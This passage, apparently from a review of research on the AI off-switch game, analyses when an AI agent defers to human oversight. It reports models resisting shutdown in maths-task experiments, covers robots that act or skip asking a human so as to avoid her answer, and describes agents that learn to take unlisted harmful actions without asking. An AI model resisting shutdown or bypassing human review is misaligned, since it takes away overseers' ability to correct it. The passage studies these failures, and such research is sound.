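| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents expect more if both wait than if both launch. But if the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Neither can gain by changing only its own move, so both launching is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in which the agents don't randomize.

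If one agent waits while the other launches, the human can choose to run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do badly. Agrawal and colleagues express this through the agent's *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes once the other agent has acted. For the first agent, this is 0.4 times the payoff of its own campaign minus 0.4 times that of the other. The mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the threshold for waiting is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is well above this threshold, so the agent launches without waiting. It is more confident about which mixture is better than it was about its own campaign, and sharing the budget lowers the stakes, which makes a noisily rational human more likely to choose wrongly.

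The failure depends on the human making mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the human is rational and the agents are certain of the payoffs, waiting is never worse than any other move. This also holds for uncertain agents, whatever they believe, because waiting only adds to the combinations of actions the human can choose from, and a rational human always picks the best one. But with a fallible human, a small departure from additive payoffs can be enough to cause the failure. If running both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent whose action has a mean payoff of 0.4 would wait on its own but launches if the other agent does, because the mean of its marginal contribution rises to 0.55.

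Even good human judgement may not help if the agents serve different people. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments, and 3 if both act immediately. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best to defer to its government if it expects the other to defer, and to act if it expects the other to act. This example lies outside their formal model, where all the agents answer to one human and share one payoff.

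For agents with a single overseer, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the effects of the agents' actions roughly add up, or rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting. Their agents move at the same time and can't communicate. They note that letting one agent move first might help, because that agent could show the other it was willing to wait.

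## Agents that can gain by refusing information, 2025

Nearly all the robots discussed so far maximize expected utility, start from a single precise prior, and are sure that they will update it by Bayes' rule. The theorem on free information holds only for agents of this kind. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet this description, an objection separate from the one about misleading answers. A robot that doesn't meet it may prefer not to hear Alice's answer, and would then have no reason to ask for it.

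An agent that is free to ignore what it learns may still predict that it will act on it. Decision theorists call an agent *sophisticated* if it predicts its own later choices and takes them as given when it decides what to do now. If a sophisticated agent expects that some news would lead it to choose an option it now considers bad, it has a reason to avoid the news. An ideal Bayesian never has this reason, because it already agrees with the choice it would make after any news it might receive.

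### Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a standard example with four lotteries of 100 tickets each.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lottery D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

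Many people prefer A to B, because A is safe, but prefer D to C. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, however they value money. Removing $1,000 from tickets 12–100 in both A and B turns the first choice into the choice between C and D, and a change that affects both options equally shouldn't matter.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that allows both preferences. To value an option, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's value, rather than half, so the agent tends to prefer safer options.

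Suppose an agent with r(x) = x² values each dollar equally. Lottery A is worth 1,000 to it, and B is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1,

so it prefers A. Now someone offers to tell it, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If the ticket is, B becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will take it. If the ticket isn't, A and B both pay $1,000. Learning first therefore amounts to choosing B, which the agent currently thinks is worse. It refuses the offer, and would even pay up to $9.90 to stay ignorant.

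Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explained such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence. Useful evidence can still lead to a worse choice, as tasting the grapes could for Savage's shopper. For an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the gains from good evidence may not make up for this risk.

The same thing can happen to Rob. Suppose he uses r(x) = x² and gives a 90% chance to a hotel being worth +60 to Alice and a 10% chance to −40. Booking at once is worth −40 + 0.9² × 100 = 41. If he thinks that Alice's answer is wrong 10% of the time, a refusal would leave him with even odds, and booking would then be worth −15 to him, so he would obey her. Seen from the start, asking leads to −40 with probability 0.01, to 0 with probability 0.18 and to +60 with probability 0.81. This is worth

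−40 + 0.99² × 40 + 0.81² × 60 ≈ 38.6,

so Rob books without asking. He avoids the question precisely because he would act on the answer. An expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would have no objection to hearing a refusal, but would book anyway, since even odds on +60 and −40 are worth +10 to it.

If Alice never erred, the cautious Rob would ask. Asking would be worth 0.9² × 60 = 48.6, and it could never turn out worse than booking or doing nothing. So this failure can happen only if the human's answers might mislead the robot, whereas the theorem that the robot always defers assumes a rational human.

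### Agents without precise probabilities

A robot may have too little information to give an event any particular probability. One way to model this is to give the robot a set of probability functions instead of one. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such an agent may pay to avoid free evidence. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a simple example.

Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Whatever the division, the probability of black is ½, so the bet's expected value is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

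Now suppose the agent could first learn which urn the coin picked. If it learns that the urn is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold all the black marbles or none. The same is true of Y. Either way, the precise probability widens into a range, an effect called *dilation*, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3.

The agent's next choice depends on its decision rule. One common rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Under this rule, the agent declines the bet whichever urn it learns, because the bet's minimum expected utility is then −1 and declining is worth 0. Learning is therefore worth 0 and not learning is worth 1, so the agent would give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid learning.

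Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee. One member is sure all the black marbles are in urn X, and another is sure they are all in urn Y. Each would want to know which urn came up if she could then decide alone, because she would bet on one urn and not the other. By her beliefs, that strategy is worth 1.5. But both know the committee will decline the bet whichever urn comes up, so they agree that the committee shouldn't find out.

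The robot would be in this position if it didn't know whether the human's nod meant yes or no. Suppose its action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1, and she will either nod or shake her head. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. After either gesture, acting is worth −1 in the worst case, so the robot would do nothing, which is worth 0. It would therefore rather not look. If it knew what a nod meant and she was rational, asking would be worth 1.5 according to every member of the committee, and the robot would ask.

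A more permissive rule avoids part of the problem. It excludes an option only if some other option ranks higher under every probability function in the set. Bradley and Steele prefer this rule because they proved that an agent using it may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. A robot's designer has less reason to be reassured, because a robot that is permitted to avoid the human's answer isn't guaranteed to ask for it.

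### Agents that doubt their own updating

Even a robot with a precise prior that maximizes expected utility can refuse free information if it isn't sure that it will update by Bayes' rule. Skyrms had pointed out that the proof needs this certainty, but his example of how it could fail was a worm in the brain. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that ordinary, reasonable agents should have such doubts. An agent can have them even if it always follows Bayes' rule.

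In one of Neth's examples, Ann is about to see two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and will choose a bet on the second. She can decline to bet, or she can back either side at stakes of 1 to win 1 or of 10 to win 2. Before the first toss, no bet is worth more than 0 to her. If the first toss is heads, she ought to give heads a probability of ⅔ on the second. The small bet on heads is then worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓, and the large one is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 10 = −2. But Ann thinks that there is a chance ε that she will read too much into the first toss, become almost sure of heads and take the large bet. Tails works the same way. Watching the first toss is therefore worth

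⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (Neth has the overconfident Ann give heads a probability of 0.9, at which the two bets are equally good. Anything higher makes the example work.)

Even with a smaller doubt, Ann would sometimes do better not to learn. Neth proved that any agent with any chance of updating wrongly would do better not to learn before some possible decision. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is actually best, and it constructs a bet. Suppose the right posterior for some claim is 0.60, but the agent might arrive at 0.61. It is offered a bet that wins 395 if the claim is true, loses 605 if it is false, and is called off if the evidence doesn't arrive. The bet is worth −5 at 0.60 and +5 at 0.61. The agent will therefore take the bet only if it updates wrongly, so getting the evidence can only hurt it.

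This theorem proves that a bad decision exists, but not that asking Alice is one. To see when asking her would be, consider the confident hotel case, in which Rob's prior for U is uniform between −10 and 90. Alice is rational and Rob hears her correctly, but he thinks there is a chance δ that he will then do the opposite of what she says, booking after a refusal and doing nothing after an approval.

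1. If he chooses correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, as before.
2. If he chooses the wrong way round, he books only the hotels that Alice would dislike, which is worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.
3. Asking is therefore worth 40.5(1 − δ) − 0.5δ = 40.5 − 41δ.

Booking immediately is worth 40, so Rob refuses to ask if δ exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The same limit applies to Alice's error rate, because a wrong choice has the same effect whoever makes it.

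Almost all of the 41 comes from good hotels that Rob would fail to book after Alice had approved them. If his only mistake were to book after a refusal, asking would be worth 40.5 − 0.5δ, which never falls below 40. A clear "yes" or "no" is about the easiest evidence to understand, and a robot that got it backwards more than one time in a hundred would have serious faults. Doubts of this kind therefore matter more when the human's response is long, indirect or hard to interpret.

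### Why updating is hard

Neth gives two reasons why an advanced AI system should have some doubt about its updating. The first is that it is a physical machine, and machines break down. The second is that a robot that gave faulty updating a probability of 0 could never discover that its updating had gone wrong.

The other reason is computational. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states, which is about a billion for 30 variables and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Updating by going through every state that fits the evidence soon becomes impossible. *Bayesian networks* store such models compactly by recording only which variables directly influence which others, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that updating in them is *NP-hard*. A fast method that worked for every network could therefore be used to solve a huge class of difficult problems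 quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning.

Updating on an observation can be computationally hard. Suppose a lamp lights if a coin lands heads or if a row of randomly set switches satisfies a long list of constraints. Someone sees the lamp lit and wants the probability that the coin landed tails. That probability is above 0 exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies every constraint, so computing it also settles whether the constraints have a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

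As Neth notes, Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate updating is NP-hard, and with continuous variables there are cases that no algorithm can compute. These results concern the hardest cases, so a robot may still do very well on the ones it meets. But the results make it difficult for a designer to promise exact updating in general, and a robot that knows it only approximates Bayes' rule can't be certain it will follow the rule.

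### If the answer takes effect automatically

A robot's doubts about its own updating matter only if it chooses again after hearing the answer. In the 2016 game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human's decision binding, so Rob's δ no longer affects the calculation and asking is worth 40.5 again. A robot that distrusts its own updating has a reason to prefer a binding answer, because it loses 41δ if it keeps the final choice.

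Neth accepts this in a footnote. Rob may refuse to defer even if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, because the answer could be misleading. If he decides what to do after hearing it, he may refuse to listen because he doubts how he will use it. So a binding switch protects against Rob's mistakes in updating but not against Alice's mistakes in answering. It also doesn't help the cautious Rob with r(x) = x², for whom asking an unreliable Alice is worth 38.6 whether her answer binds him or he chooses to obey it.

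A referee suggested to Neth that if unusual decision theories make AI systems unsafe, designers should not use them. Neth calls this reasonable but thinks it has a significant drawback. Many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want an assistant acting for them to share these attitudes. Someone who would pay extra for a refundable ticket might not want an agent that considers only averages. The drawback may well be acceptable for a system that could do irreversible harm. But avoiding these theories would not resolve doubts about updating, since the Rob who refuses to ask at a δ of 2% already maximizes expected utility.

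### Neth's dilemma

Neth concludes that any proof that an AI system will be safe has to assume something about how the system makes decisions and what it can know. Interesting guarantees need strong assumptions, such as the robot's certainty about how it will update its beliefs and perfect access to human preferences, and many real systems may not satisfy them. If a robot may doubt its updating or the human's answer, nobody can prove that it will always defer.

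Neth leaves open whether some assumptions in between might be "just right". The hotel calculation suggests what such a guarantee could look like. If the human is rational, a robot with a δ below 1% will ask whenever it expects that deciding without her would lose at least 1% of the total stakes. That would cover a large class of imperfect robots. But it would not cover a robot that is nearly certain its plan is good, which is the robot people most need to be able to stop if it is wrong.

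## What readers have taken the result to show, 2019 to 2026

Neth wrote partly in answer to Stuart Russell. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that Neth quotes, Russell called the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He reasoned that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too. He saw the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI.

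Russell's slides for a 2019 talk, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, list two theorems together, that the robot has a positive incentive to let someone switch it off and that the robot is provably beneficial. If "beneficial" means that the human's expected payoff with the robot is at least 0, the payoff with it switched off, then the two theorems need different assumptions.

If the robot's prior is correct, its best move is worth at least 0 on average, because it can always switch itself off for a payoff of 0. This holds even if the human makes mistakes, but the best move may then be to act without asking. If the human is rational and the robot defers, her payoff is never below 0, however bad the robot's prior is. But a robot whose prior contains no harmful outcomes has no positive incentive to defer. People would most want a switch when the prior is wrong and the human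 is fallible, and in that case neither guarantee holds.

Shorter accounts tend to leave out these conditions. In a Gulf News profile, Russell said of his approach, "We show that it will allow itself to be switched off." The model supports the narrower claim that, if the human always judges correctly, a robot that wants what she wants and thinks its plan might help or harm her expects to do best by letting her decide.

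Hadfield-Menell has made more modest claims. In the interview with Filan, he called assistance games an analytical tool "first and foremost". He said the off-switch paper was partly meant to convince AI researchers that a system with a task has an incentive to keep itself running, a point Russell had been making in talks. Asked whether it had worked, he said "Not really", mainly because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns.

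### A request to shut down as a warning

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the result to argue that shutdown may be less of a problem than many people fear. Thorstad was answering three theorems from *The Shutdown Problem*, by another philosopher, Thornley.

In Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. As in the examples of Soares and colleagues, it tries to prevent a press if it prefers carrying on, and to cause one if it prefers shutting down. The proof uses six conditions that are weaker than assuming the agent maximizes expected utility, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

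An agent could escape the first theorem by having no preference about shutdown, but Thornley's second theorem shows that this is hard for a useful agent. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and always prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. The third theorem shows that patient agents will give something up to influence the button. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would sacrifice today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

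Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Thorstad adds a step in which a human can request shutdown before the agent chooses. The request is a credible sign that continuing could be disastrous, so the agent should raise its estimate of the probability of disaster and may then prefer to be off. Thorstad calls this the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and cites the off-switch paper for it.

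For example, suppose carrying on is worth +10 to an agent normally and −1,000 in a disaster, shutting down is worth 0, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. Without a request to shut down, carrying on is worth about +9. Now suppose people request shutdown 95% of the time if a disaster is coming and 5% of the time if not. A request raises the probability of disaster to about 1.9%, which makes carrying on worth about −8.9, so the agent shuts down. It also has no reason to stop people from making requests, since obeying them raises its expected utility by 0.45.

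After the request, this agent prefers to shut down, so Thornley's theorem still implies that it will try to cause a button press. Thornley counts that as a failure, because a useful agent shouldn't press its own button. Thorstad drops this requirement, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

The argument works only if people's requests are reliable enough. If they raised false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5%, carrying on after a request would be worth about +5, and the agent would ignore requests. The argument also fails if the agent has already learned everything it could learn from a request, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Most importantly, the agent must count a human disaster as a loss. If it gets +10 whether or not there is a disaster, it learns from a request only that somebody may be about to press the button.

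Thornley's paper treats the shutdown button as a safeguard in case developers fail to create agents that do what people want. Thornley argues that they may well fail because human preferences are complex and deep learning is a huge automated process of trial and error whose results even the engineers barely understand. An argument that relies on the agent's concern for people assumes that this failure has not happened.

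Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want without being so indifferent that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as a disobedient dog still won't eat its owner. The calculation gives this reply some support. If the harm to people from the disaster were 100,000 instead of 1,000, an agent that gave their losses only about half a percent of the weight it gave its own task would still shut down when asked. A small concern for people can therefore be enough when the stakes are high, provided that the agent and people agree on what counts as a human loss.

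Thornley also considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its aversion might be too weak to stop it when tampering offers an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop.

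So the dispute depends on what trained agents will care about, and the off-switch theorem can't resolve that, because it assumes a robot that already shares the human's payoff. Thorstad has good reason to say that Thornley's theorems don't by themselves show that a catastrophic agent would resist shutdown, but this doesn't show that such an agent would comply.

### Four ways to overstate the theorem

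For the theorem to give a robot a reason to accept shutdown, the robot must be uncertain whether the human would be better off if it stopped, and she must know something about this that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell told Filan much the same: the robot is unsure how to evaluate its actions, and it knows that the person's behaviour reveals information about this. People sometimes take the theorem to show that any AI system uncertain about its objective will accept shutdown. Russell comes close to this in his 2019 slides, where he contrasts a robot that has been given an objective with one that is uncertain about it. But a coffee robot that doesn't know whether to deliver as many cups as possible or as many litres still has the usual reason to disable its switch, because it delivers nothing by either measure if it is off. And a robot that can't tell whether a drug would help its owner gains nothing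 by deferring to her if she knows no more about the drug than it does.

Another overstatement is that more uncertainty is always safer. This leaves out the human's mistakes and the value lost when a robot discards good evidence, and it assumes that there is somebody to ask. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell described a robot whose designers had prepared it for dirt paths and grass but had never thought about lava. The robot could correctly infer that it didn't know how good or bad lava was. But if it planned for the average case, it might still drive straight through, because for all it knew lava was as likely to be wonderful as terrible. To make the robot avoid lava, Hadfield-Menell had it plan for bad cases instead, and he found that he also had to specify what it should fall back on when unsure.

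The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with goals of its own would reason this way. Suppose the agent's payoff is V, while the human still decides according to her own utility U. By the same algebra as before, its incentive to defer is

Cov(π(U), V) − |E[V]| × (the chance that she overrules the agent).

If V has nothing to do with U, the covariance is 0 and the human's decisions are no more useful to the agent than shutdowns caused by lightning. If the plans that serve V best are the ones that alarm her most, the covariance is negative and her decisions are less useful than that. The agent can have a positive incentive to defer only if the plans she stops tend to be bad for V as well. *The Veto Variable* allows for this by limiting its argument to agents that regard both their goal and their competence as settled. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes has some reason to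 keep them in charge, even if it doesn't share their goals.

The theorem describes what a robot with the right payoff and a suitable prior would do, but some readers treat it as instructions for building a deferential machine. It does not explain how to give a machine that payoff or prior. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because inference methods at the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need. He thought the theory was more useful for guiding research, especially toward better estimates of uncertainty about utilities.

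These mistakes are easy to make. The proof takes a few lines, and Hadfield-Menell values the model partly because he can explain it to friends with no technical training. The story is also familiar. A considerate assistant asks when it isn't sure what you want, and listeners naturally imagine the robot as considerate.

The robot in the off-switch game has the objective of maximizing the human's utility, and it is unsure only how much utility a particular action has. Calling it "uncertain about its objective" makes it sound like a machine with a purpose of its own and enough self-doubt to be humble. Its apparent consideration for the human comes entirely from the payoff table, which gives both players the same payoffs. This assumption needs no separate statement in the proof because U stands for both players' utility.

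### What tests on language models can show

Researchers have also tested whether language models comply with shutdown. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then made the instructions clearer by explaining exactly how to comply, and the three models they tested stopped resisting.

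Thorstad reads these results as weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing harmful was at stake and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. They are even weaker evidence about the off-switch theorem, which concerns an agent with a particular payoff and prior, interacting with a human who knows what she wants. Nobody knows whether these models have anything like a prior over the user's utility. A model that resists may just be finishing its task, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. If a model complies, it might be treating the instruction as evidence about what the user wants, as the robot in the game would, or it may just have learned to follow instructions.

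A more relevant experiment would vary the quantities in the formula for Δ. Researchers could tell a model that the person at the switch has information it lacks, that the person answers at random, or that a wrong decision would have very bad consequences, and see whether its tendency to defer changes as the formula predicts. A match would show that the model behaves like the robot in the game, but the theorem is true regardless of how any model behaves.

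### Guarantees without uncertainty about preferences

Some researchers have stopped relying on the robot's uncertainty and tried to build deference in directly. Thornley suggests giving up complete preferences, so that the agent has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. According to Thorstad, Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents of this kind to collect coins in grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents choose more or less at random between a short game and a long one, and collect coins efficiently in either. They therefore have no reason to try to get more time, whatever they believe about people. Thorstad objects that extra time is often worth having. These agents would pass up the long game about half the time even if it contained a thousand times as many coins.

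Nayebi rewards deference itself. The agent's five utilities cover, in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of them. Waiting for the human scores +1 for deference, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1, so waiting gains 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on deference. The most that waiting could lose on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the largest size the task utility can have. Nayebi sets the weights so that

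2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

and the agent then always waits. The inequality doesn't depend on how rational the human is or on what either side can see.

In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, the best robot runs legacy code without asking, whereas Nayebi's agent would always ask. If the agent couldn't tell the human which code it had, always asking would lower the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi lets the agent send truthful messages, and if it tells the human which code it has, the payoff rises to 2.

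Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent. An obedient agent may wait for a human who then approves something harmful, and a helpful agent may ignore its off switch. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops the agent whenever stopping is better given what she knows, and that shutting down at the start would do no harm on average. The human's judgement therefore still affects whether the agent does any good, but no longer affects whether it defers.

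Another version covers agents that learn the five utilities imperfectly. For these agents, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the error, which includes the largest mistake the agent makes about its total utility in any possible situation. Developers can measure mistakes in the situations they test, but limiting the largest mistake across all possible situations is much harder. Thornley's worry about narrow aversions applies here too, since an agent could learn to defer in every case it met in training and still have a large error in a case it never met.

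Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave the original AI system unchanged and add a layer that learns when to ask. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change what happens only if the agent has asked. Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. It assumes a *potential game*, in which any gain a player makes by changing its own policy equals the change in one shared quantity. It also assumes that the part of the human's value outside this quantity doesn't fall when the agent asks less.

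1. The agent's gain equals the change in the shared quantity, so the shared quantity has not fallen.
2. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus any change in the rest of her value.
3. By assumption, the rest of her value has not fallen either, so she is no worse off.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but this makes the theorem obvious, as Overman and Bayati more or less acknowledge. They also allow each player's reward to differ from a common one by up to κ per step. The human's loss is then at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor for delay. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40, which is a weak guarantee given that the penalty for an unsafe action in their grid-world experiment is 50.

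In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid and then put lava in its way. The simulated human could recognize lava but knew nothing about the route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero as the two learned together, and by the end each was intervening about 28% of the time. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models on 144 scenarios of risky office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. This also reduced safety violations, but one of the models played the human, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

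The agent in these experiments has no prior over what the human wants. It learns to ask because the shared reward penalizes unsafe actions heavily and asking and overseeing only slightly. Somebody therefore has to specify which actions are unsafe. If a harmful action is missing from that list, asking about it slightly reduces the reward with no benefit, so the agent learns to take the action without asking.
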